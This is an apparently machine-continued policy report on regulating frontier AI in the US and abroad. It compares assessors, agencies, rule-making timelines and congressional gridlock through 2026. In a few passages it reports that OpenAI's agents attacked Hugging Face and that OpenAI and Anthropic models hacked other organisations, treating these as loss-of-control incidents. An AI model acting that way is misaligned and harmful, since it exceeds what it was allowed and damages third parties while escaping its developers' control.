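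### The National Security Agency and the Super Intelligence Force

The June 2026 executive order that set up the voluntary review of frontier models also gives a role to the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's classified networks. It already has much of what CAISI lacks, including staff with security clearances and classified computers. Few organisations outside the AI companies are better placed to judge whether a model can break into a well-defended network. The NSA has less obvious expertise in pathogens or in measuring how far AI speeds up AI research.

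Because the review is voluntary, a developer can legally decline it. If the NSA found a serious danger, it might classify the finding, and then other developers could not learn from it and outsiders could not check it. The agency also breaks into foreign systems as part of its job, so it may see a model that is very good at hacking partly as a useful tool. That is awkward for a body that is supposed to judge whether the model is safe.

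Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after signing the accord with the AI companies. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (October 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. A presidential task force can start quickly because it usually borrows its staff from existing agencies. It can get those agencies to share information and recommend that they use their powers, such as export controls. But the president can't give it power over companies just by creating it.

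Neither body is independent of the White House. Officials answering to a president who treats AI as a race will find it hard to recommend a long halt, though they might well act against a specific threat to national security.

### Private assessors

Several proposals, including the two House bills, would have private firms do much of the checking. A government body would accredit the firms, and each developer would hire and pay one. This would let the government draw on people it could not afford to employ.

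California's legislature passed two bills to organise a market for independent AI assessors and had sent both to Governor Gavin Newsom by 9 September 2026. OpenAI's head of global affairs endorsed them that day in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). SB 813 would set up a process for designating qualified, independent organisations to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would make AI auditors register and meet requirements on independence, transparency and accountability. The bills mainly regulate the assessors, and developers' duties come from other laws.

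SB 813 began in 2025 as a more ambitious bill. It would have given developers certified by a state-approved private body a defence against some injury lawsuits. Companies would have had a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the body that granted it most easily.

OpenAI would prefer the federal government to regulate assessors, so that one set of standards covers their qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. Lehane supports the California bills as a way to start while Congress has not acted. A state could start sooner, but a firm approved in California would still lack access to classified information about weapons, which it might need to assess the most serious risks.

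A developer that chooses and pays its assessor can still look for a lenient one, and the FRONTIER Act's threat to revoke assessors' licences is weaker when very few firms can do the work. If only three firms could assess a frontier model, the government might hesitate to revoke one firm's licence because the other two might not have the staff to take over its work.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other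 inspectors repeat a sample of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

AI regulators could copy most of this scheme. Each developer would pay a fee into a common fund, and the regulator would choose an assessor at random and change it every year or two. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy. An inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again, but two competent teams can test the same AI model and disagree in good faith about how dangerous it is. Random assignment would remove the assessor's reason to please the developer, but it would not make the measurements better.

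Khan questions whether private assessors are needed. The federal government uses them to check the security of cloud-computing services because there are too many for officials to check, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors might start sooner than a new industry, would have no client to please and could work more closely with classified data. Khan accepts that a mixture of government and private assessors may become reasonable as companies produce more models and use more of them internally.

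That argument is persuasive for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where the government has secret knowledge that private firms lack. It is weaker for routine work, such as checking that a company kept its records and followed its own framework. Ordinary auditors could learn to do that fairly quickly, which would leave the government's scarce experts free to test models' most dangerous abilities.

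### An international agency

A national regulator cannot control developers abroad, so some proposals add an international one. Most, including PauseAI's, take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, wrote that the world would probably need a similar agency eventually. The agency they proposed would cover projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

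OpenAI's recent language is more cautious. Lehane promises to advocate "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities and to deciding when development should slow or stop. National regulators could agree on compatible approaches without a central authority. This would be much easier to arrange, but each government could still ignore the others.

The IAEA has limited power. Its safety standards generally bind only the member states that choose to adopt them, and its inspections rest on agreements that individual states have signed. When a country breaks such an agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain each have a veto. An AI agency built the same way could expose a violation by an American or Chinese company, but either government could block the council from acting on it.

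A stronger agency would need a treaty that made its decisions binding on member states, which would then enforce them against companies. Governments would also have to agree on who chose its director and how many votes each country had. The IAEA began work in 1957, more than three years after President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it, even though far fewer private companies were involved than in AI.

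The Sanders-Casar bill would require the new department to work with the State Department to seek international agreements banning superintelligence. But at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, Roll Call reports.

The United Nations has so far created only advisory institutions. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and write an annual report on the risks, opportunities and impacts of AI. The reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over American objections. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

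Neither the panel nor the dialogue can inspect companies or set rules. The panel could still be useful if governments later want a shared scientific basis for deciding when to end a pause, especially since its members come from many countries. This would require a new agreement, because no government currently has to respond to the panel's reports.

### A new agency or a larger existing one?

Speed is a strong argument for expanding CAISI. It already has an office, working relationships with developers and a parent department, Commerce, that can issue regulations on other subjects. A new department would have to establish its own office, relationships and legal authority while writing its first rules. This difference would matter less during a pause, because the new department would have time to prepare, but the delay would burden everyone waiting for development to resume.

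A new agency and an expanded CAISI would differ less in expertise. Both would recruit from the same few hundred people, and a law could let either one pay higher salaries. A new agency might attract researchers who want to build something important, while CAISI can offer them work immediately. An expanded CAISI is also more likely to keep its current staff, whom a new agency might hire away.

Possible regulators are harder to compare on the risk of capture, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, so a Commerce Secretary who halted a leading American model would be working against much of the department's purpose. The Interior Department's Minerals Management Service had a similar conflict, because it both collected money from offshore oil production and policed its safety. After the Deepwater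 Horizon disaster of 2010, the government broke up the service to separate the two jobs.

A new agency with safety as its only purpose would avoid that conflict but could still depend on companies for knowledge. According to Khan, Anthropic's June framework proposes a testing regime like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has long specialised in aircraft safety. Yet the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and Congress then tightened the FAA's control over such arrangements.

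The same thing could happen more quietly with AI. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its measurements with the developers and rely on data they supplied. Khan argues that whoever defines the benchmark for recursive self-improvement decides what counts as dangerous, so companies could shape the rules even if Congress wrote a neutral statute. Officials could not sensibly exclude the developers, who know the most about the models. Khan would instead have the government publish its methods, get independent researchers to validate them and keep the final say over their content.

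On balance, CAISI and the Commerce Department are a sensible place to start, because a better-designed agency that opened in 2029 would miss several generations of models. Congress could guard against capture from the beginning by separating CAISI's evaluators from the officials who promote exports, and by requiring the Secretary to publish a reason for overruling any finding that a model is dangerous. If the arrangement proved too friendly to industry, Congress could move the evaluators into an independent agency, which would then open with a trained staff.

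## How long have binding rules taken to make?

American state laws on frontier AI have mostly taken about two years from the first bill to the date their main duties apply. The European Union took more than four years to apply its rules for general-purpose models, and China took four months. In two earlier cases, both in American biology, a halt preceded the rules by about two years for genetic engineering and just over three for research on dangerous pathogens.

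The table shows the time from the first formal proposal, or from the halt if there was one, to the date the rule applied, rounded to the nearest month. Some of the dates are in the future.

| Rule | Proposal or halt | Adopted | Applied | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4 |
| Illinois, developer registration | 3 February 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 11 |
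| US Atomic Energy Act | 3 October 1945 | 1 August 1946 | 1 January 1947 | 15 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 27 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 21 |
| California, SB 1047 and then SB 53 | 7 February 2024 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 23 |
| Illinois, safety frameworks and audits | 3 February 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2028 | 23 |
| US recombinant DNA guidelines | Halt, 26 July 1974 | 23 June 1976 | 23 June 1976 | 23 |
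| US pathogen research policy | Halt, 17 October 2014 | 19 December 2017 | 19 December 2017 | 38 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2028 | 87 |
| US pathogen research policy, second attempt | Halt, 5 May 2025 | Missed its deadline of September 2025 | – | More than 4 |

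Some of these counts depend heavily on where they start. California's starts with a bill that the governor vetoed, and would be 15 months if it started with the veto. The Illinois count starts with an earlier bill of the same name, which never left committee.

The FRONTIER Act was introduced in the US House in July 2026. If it took 21 to 23 months to take effect, developers would have to comply from about spring 2028. A laboratory that finished a new generation of models every 90 days would finish about seven by then.

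### The EU AI Act

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the governments of 27 countries then had to agree on a text that covered everything from software for sorting job applications to AI in medical devices. The Commission's draft had no specific duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when the negotiations were well advanced, and in June 2023 Parliament proposed duties for general-purpose models. Those duties began to apply about 26 months later, which made the EU only slightly slower than California on this part of the law.

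*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes two tiers of duties. Developers of models trained with at least 10^23 operations must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. If a model was trained with at least 10^25 operations, they must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. The European Commission's AI Office can move a smaller model into the upper tier if it considers the model dangerous enough.

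The act describes these duties only broadly. Most of the detail is in a code of practice, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply. The code came out on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. It calls for outside evaluators unless the model resembles one already known to be safe, or the company can't find qualified people. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Meta refused to sign, but the act's duties still apply to it.

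The Commission could not fine a developer for breaking these duties until 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the law.

The high-risk rules have taken much longer. They cover AI in areas such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, and AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as machinery and toys. Companies can show that they meet these rules by following harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by the end of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the standards were not going to be ready by August 2026 either, when most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. Another law firm, CMS, adds that official guidance was late and that member states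 were slow to set up enforcement authorities.

The EU therefore postponed the rules, and even that took eight months. The Commission proposed the change in November 2025. One round of talks failed on 29 April 2026, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

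The AI Act is a poor guide to how long a narrow American law would take, since it covers far more than frontier models and needed the support of many governments. The delay in the standards is more relevant. Companies could go on selling high-risk systems while they waited for the standards, so the delay did them little harm. If the EU had banned those systems until the standards were ready, the same delay would have extended the ban by 12 to 16 months. A delay in writing the rules would also extend the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill, which lasts until a new department has set clear rules.

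### California, New York and Illinois

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely and to hire outside auditors. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. IAPP's *Last-minute legislative decisions shape California's AI, privacy regimes* quotes his veto message, in which he objected that it did not account for whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments". He also thought smaller models might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

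Newsom then commissioned a report from outside experts, who published it in June 2025. Wiener used it to expand SB 53, a more modest bill. In July 2025 legislators added a requirement for outside audits but removed it before the final vote. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect three months later.

New York's legislature was quicker. The Senate version of its RAISE Act was introduced on 27 March 2025 and passed on 12 June, according to BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul then took six months to sign it. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it the following year, and MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* (2025) reports that Hochul has done this with roughly one bill in seven. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance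 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

The amendments weakened the law and delayed its start. According to *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the bill legislators passed in June 2025 set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that, and would have applied 90 days after the governor signed it. The final law cut these fines to $1 million and $3 million, and applies more than a year after the signing. It also drops a ban on releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But the amendments also created an oversight office that can write further rules, which California's law lacks.

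In 2026 Illinois legislators passed an AI safety bill in under three weeks by replacing the text of an unrelated bill. Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026) records a separate AI safety bill, filed on 3 February 2026, that stalled in the Senate. SB 315 had cleared a Senate committee in March 2025, when it was about predatory lending, as Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* notes. On 11 May 2026 Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed an amendment that replaced its whole text with an AI safety law. Both chambers had passed it by 29 May, with a vote of 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

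It helped that Illinois could copy most of the bill's text from the other two states. Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, while the trade group Chamber of Progress criticised its audits as "all liability and no standards". According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, the sponsors also answered concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and the state's emergency agency by clarifying who could do the audits and how auditors would protect company secrets, and they delayed the effective date from 2027 to 2028.

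### What the state laws require

The three laws have the same core, which closely resembles the Great American AI Act. They share its thresholds (10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue) and, in essence, its definition of a catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report on each new model before releasing it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the laws, which differ mainly as follows:

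| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | Not required | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
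| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the three state laws lets officials stop a model because it is dangerous, so they are good evidence of how long disclosure rules take to make but weaker evidence for anything stricter. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while the ones that became law mirrored what the industry was already doing. Turning leading companies' existing practice into a legal duty took roughly two years. Illinois is a partial exception because its audit requirement goes further than the other states' laws, but developers have until 2028 to prepare for it.

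One could see this as the right order. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that required transparency is the best starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. A disclosure law can also give lawmakers the information they need to write stricter rules later.

But even California's light rules fell behind events within a year. SB 53 had applied for about seven months when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Under the law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. The law also covers models that deceive their developers, but it excludes tests designed to bring out deception and requires a material increase in catastrophic risk. A company could therefore have argued that it didn't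 have to report the attack.

Newsom's response suggests that the law had a gap. On 18 September 2026 he told state agencies to recommend how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hacking. He also asked for recommendations on placing outside evaluators in AI companies and on a "kill switch", which had been in the bill he vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

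The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory standards on 18 November. By then, the kill switch had been under discussion in Sacramento for 33 months, though the agencies took only two months to produce their report. According to AI Special Session's *Newsom*, a campaign page, the report's proposals would let the state cap automated AI research once it created a material risk of catastrophe, but the report says "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The report isn't binding without a new law. The campaigners want an immediate cap and a special session of the legislature, which they want Newsom to call before he leaves office in January.

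New York has used the time between signing the RAISE Act and enforcing it to build a regulator. Governor Hochul announced the oversight office's first full-time employee on 21 September 2026, nine months after she signed the act (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By mid-November the office had opened registration for developers, and the state's attorney general had announced an enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). If the law had applied in March 2026, as legislators first intended, developers would have had to send incident reports to an office with no full-time staff.

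### China's generative AI measures

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared. It took public comments for a month and issued the final rules with six other agencies in July. The rules took effect on 15 August.

The agency could move this fast largely because it already had the legal power. The measures rest on cybersecurity and data laws that China's legislature passed between 2016 and 2021, so the legislature didn't have to pass a new one. The agency had also recently written rules for recommendation algorithms and for synthetic images and video, and it reused parts of them, including a public registry of algorithms.

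A company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must use lawfully obtained training data, label certain generated content and stop its service from producing content the state forbids. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, the large chatbots needed official approval before a public launch. Baidu and several other companies got it within about two weeks of the rules taking effect.

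The measures had applied for more than six months before a national standards committee published detailed testing requirements at the end of February 2024. Until then, officials used their own judgement about which services were acceptable. The EU was unwilling to apply its high-risk rules this way, because European companies need to be able to find out from published documents what the law requires of them.

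China's measures are much less useful as a model for a pause. They exempt research and development that a company doesn't offer to the public, so they don't limit training or internal use, and they mainly address content rather than catastrophic risk. The final version was also more lenient than the draft. Under the draft, companies would have had to guarantee that their training data was accurate, but under the final version they only had to take effective steps to improve its accuracy. An American agency that wanted to work at this speed would first need Congress to give it the power, and would then face a slower rulemaking procedure and probably lawsuits.

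### Recombinant DNA

Halting something is usually quicker than writing rules for it. In July 2026, Governor Hochul halted the construction of large data centres in New York for a year by executive order, while the safety law she had signed seven months earlier had still not taken effect. For proposals to pause AI, how long the rules then take to write matters more than how quickly a halt can be imposed. Two American examples from biology show how long that can be.

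By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, and some of them worried about creating a new disease by accident. On 26 July 1974 a group of scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert genes from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer. The letter had no legal force, but researchers almost everywhere seem to have complied.

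In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could go ahead with precautions that matched the risk, and that a few kinds of experiment should wait. This ended the original halt after about seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, took another 16 months to turn the principles into guidelines. These set four levels of physical containment, required weakened bacteria for the riskier experiments and prohibited some experiments altogether.

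The NIH guidelines came quickly for several reasons. The people who understood the danger wrote most of the rules. They left deliberate misuse, such as biological weapons, off the agenda at Asilomar. Laboratories already knew how to contain dangerous microbes, so the NIH could adapt existing methods. The agency also needed no new law, because it could make the guidelines a condition of its grants.

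The scientists also used the time for technical work. At Asilomar they had hoped to develop bacteria fairly soon that could not survive outside a laboratory. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama in Birmingham spent more than a year engineering such a strain. Supporters of an AI pause hope for similar technical progress, but Curtiss had a clear target that other people could test, and it is much harder to say what experiment would confirm that an AI system is safe.

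Recombinant DNA research differed from AI mainly in how it was funded. Almost everyone doing it in 1974 depended on public grants, and a laboratory that ignored the NIH could lose its funding. The guidelines did not bind private companies, which mostly followed them voluntarily. In 1977 and 1978, Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none of them. Frontier AI developers pay for their research with private capital, so withholding grants would barely affect them. They also have more to lose from waiting. Berg's letter asked biologists to postpone only a few experiments, whereas a pause on frontier training would stop these companies' main work.

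In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, worried about research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked for a halt to the riskier experiments in the city. It set up a review board of ordinary citizens, and in February 1977 it passed an ordinance that applied to every laboratory in the city, including privately funded ones. This took only seven months, mainly because the council could adopt the new NIH guidelines and add a few requirements. A legislature can work quickly if somebody else has already written a good standard, which is a reason to work on AI standards now, whether or not a pause happens.

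### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

The second case went less well. On 17 October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more deadly or more contagious. It asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy on such research, an exit condition much like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill.

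An advisory board held public meetings, and the NIH paid a consultancy for a long study of risks and benefits. The board made its recommendations in May 2016. The White House issued general guidance in January 2017, and the Department of Health and Human Services finished its own policy on 19 December 2017, the day the NIH lifted the pause. Under the policy, a panel of officials reviewed the riskiest proposals before the department could fund them.

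Thirty-eight months is a long time for a policy that needed no vote in Congress and affected very few people. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten. The exemptions probably reduced the pressure to finish the policy, since the remaining scientists were too few to have much political influence. AI companies would push much harder to end a pause, which might produce rules sooner.

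In May 2024, the Biden administration published a broader policy to replace the 2017 one, to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order that suspended federal funding for dangerous research of this kind and gave the White House science office 120 days to write another policy. The NIH suspended dozens of studies that summer. The deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy.

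Unlike the 2014 pause, the 2025 order set a firm deadline for the rules. This made little difference, because the officials who missed it faced no consequences and the research stayed suspended. An AI pause would need a consequence for missing the deadline, such as the pause ending automatically or interim rules taking effect.

Trump's order also called for a strategy, within 180 days, for research that receives no federal money. Officials had known since at least 2014 that the rules didn't cover such research. Nearly all AI development would fall into the same gap, so a government that wanted to impose a pause would need a new statute or some existing power over companies, such as export controls.

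### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Congress has regulated a dangerous new technology quickly at least once. The first bill on atomic energy reached the House on 3 October 1945, less than two months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Many scientists opposed it because they thought it gave the military too much control. Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill in December, and President Harry Truman signed a version of it on 1 August 1946. The new Atomic Energy Commission, which had five civilian members, took over from the army on 1 January 1947.

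The act was far stricter than anything in the current AI bills except the Sanders-Casar ban. It made the government the owner of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and of nearly all the facilities that could produce it. Private companies could work for the commission as contractors but could not build their own reactors. People who passed on secret data in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

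Congress could pass such a strict law more easily because the government already owned the technology. The army had paid for the bomb and controlled the factories, so Congress was mostly deciding which officials would run them. No company lost a product, and there were no customers to complain. To put frontier AI in the same position, Congress would have to take over some of the world's most valuable companies or ban their main work.

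The period after August 1954, when Congress let private companies own reactors, is a better comparison. The Atomic Energy Commission had to write safety rules for an industry it didn't own. It published its basic licensing regulations in January 1956, about 17 months after the new law. They were fairly general, and staff judged each reactor largely on its own merits. The commission did not adopt general design criteria for nuclear power plants until 1971. Its experience supports starting with broad duties and a regulator that can refuse permission, then adding technical detail as people learn more. But the commission had run its own reactors for nearly a decade before it licensed anyone else's, and AI regulators would have no comparable experience.

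The 1946 act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the model for Senator Slotkin's proposed committee. The joint committee had nine members from each chamber, no more than five of whom could belong to the same party. Congress sent it all bills on atomic energy, and the commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed". This gave a small group of legislators unusual expertise and let them write laws without waiting for several other committees.

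The committee became one of the strongest supporters of the industry it oversaw. It pressed the commission to build reactors faster, and people who criticized reactor safety had no other committee in Congress to turn to. Congress abolished it in 1977. Members of an AI committee with the same monopoly would also gain influence as the industry grew. Congress could limit that risk by making the committee expire after a few years, once the first law was in place.

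## Why has the US Congress not passed a law?

Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress in 2025 and 2026, and their leaders had not scheduled a floor vote on any frontier AI safety bill by the time members left to campaign for the midterm elections. President Trump opposed new restrictions on American AI companies. People who wanted regulation also disagreed about whether a federal law should override, or preempt, state laws on the same matter. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will control the calendar from January, but they will still need Republican votes in the Senate and probably Trump's signature.

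### Where the bills stopped

A bill normally goes first to a committee, which can hold hearings, amend the text and send it to the full chamber. Most bills never leave committee. In the House, the Speaker largely decides what reaches the floor, and a simple majority passes it. The Senate's majority leader has a similar role, but most bills there need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text, which the president can sign or veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

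| Bill | Main sponsors | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws | House Republicans, Sen. Ted Cruz | Passed the House in May 2025. The Senate removed it in July 2025 |
| Testing programme at the Energy Department | Sens. Hawley and Blumenthal | Introduced in 2025. No floor vote by mid-September 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
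| FRONTIER Act | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | In a House committee in September 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Reps. Lieu and Moran | No floor vote by mid-September 2026 |
| Innovation and accountability bill | Sens. Thune and Klobuchar | Text not public in mid-September 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sen. Sanders, Rep. Casar | Introduced on 23 September 2026 |

The only proposal in the table to get a floor vote would have reduced regulation. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

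House members can bypass the Speaker with a discharge petition, which forces a floor vote if 218 of them sign. Axios' *Hill Leaders* (2026) reported in May that ten petitions had reached that number, whereas fewer than one per Congress had succeeded over the previous 90 years. Supporters of an AI bill could have tried this, since Democrats needed only a few Republicans to join them. But a petition works best for a single bill with a settled text, and several AI bills were competing with each other.

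### The fight over state laws

In 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package. They chose that bill because budget rules let the Senate pass it with a simple majority. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) recounts. Cruz, who had led the Senate effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose.

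In October 2025, Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) reported that Senator Cruz was still interested in a moratorium, perhaps as part of a must-pass bill. Supporters of preemption then tried to attach one to the annual defence bill, but this attempt also failed. House members had objected, in a letter from the Office of Representative Ross, that it would wipe out state and local efforts to protect women and girls from harassment with AI tools.

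Trump responded with an executive order in December 2025. It set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined ways to restrict federal funding for states with "onerous" ones, according to CSIS. An order can't repeal a state law, so the president still needed Congress to do that. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a light-touch national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. House Speaker Mike Johnson and other senior Republicans replied that "Congress must take action" and promised to work with Democrats, according to *Johnson Says GOP to Work With Democrats to Implement AI Policy* (Salcedo, 2026). Johnson was therefore willing to legislate on AI that spring, at least on the White House's terms.

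The Great American AI Act, released in June as a compromise, would bar states for three years from regulating how developers build AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce their laws on civil rights, labour, copyright and privacy. A document from Trahan's office listed some of the state laws that would be blocked, including a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Critics complained that this word left it largely unclear whether those laws would be adopted or eliminated.

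The reaction to the draft was mostly hostile, and Trahan lost support among Democrats. A House Democratic commission on AI, led by Representatives Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, announced on the day of the release that it couldn't support a draft that "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that the AFL-CIO (the largest US federation of trade unions), the American Civil Liberties Union and the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation all opposed the preemption. The draft didn't win over the Republican leadership either. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise supported preemption but wanted the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee, rather than Obernolte, to write the AI legislation.

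### Why preemption divides supporters of regulation

Trahan and her allies can argue that a federal law won't pass without preemption. Republicans and most large developers want a single national standard, so a bill that sets one has some chance of getting 60 votes in the Senate. A national law would also protect people in states that have no AI safety law. Trahan said in September that her legislation should "just be the start", and a freeze that expires after three years would give Congress a reason to revisit the subject.

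Opponents reply that states would give up existing laws in exchange for promised federal duties, which might be weak, late or poorly enforced, and that no state could respond to a new danger in the meantime. California, for example, announced plans in November for mandatory standards that would go beyond its current law. A freeze on state rules about AI development would probably block most of these standards.

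The opponents also want different things. A safety group might accept preemption in return for a federal power to stop dangerous models, but that power would not help a union worried about jobs, or a writer who wants to know which books a company used for training. Improving the safety provisions would therefore win over only some of them.

Some Democrats seem open to a deal. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes preempting state laws if the federal standard is too weak, which suggests that a strong enough standard might persuade her. Congress could instead set a federal minimum and let states be stricter. Developers like this much less, because they could still face 50 sets of rules.

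The value of the exchange depends on what Congress offers. The three state laws already require safety frameworks and incident reports, so overriding them to impose the same duties federally would gain little beyond wider coverage. An emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act would be worth more, since no state has one. Preemption is the most valuable thing supporters of regulation can offer the industry, and trading it for disclosure rules alone would be a mistake.

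### September 2026

Democrats had been pressing Speaker Johnson since the summer. On 10 August, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations, the Office of Representative Casar (2026) published a letter asking Johnson to schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies. Casar put much of the blame on Congress, which he said had "completely failed to respond", according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*.

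Congress also had little time left. On 9 September, Semafor's *House calendar crunch leaves unfinished business* (2026) reported that the House planned to sit for only one more week before the midterms and hadn't finished the defence bill or the farm bill. Republicans had already played down the chances of a vote on data centres, even though these worried many voters. Representative Mike Simpson of Idaho thought Congress should debate data centres but did not know whether it could before the end of the year (Wu, 2026, *House Republicans may stick around — but not for AI work*).

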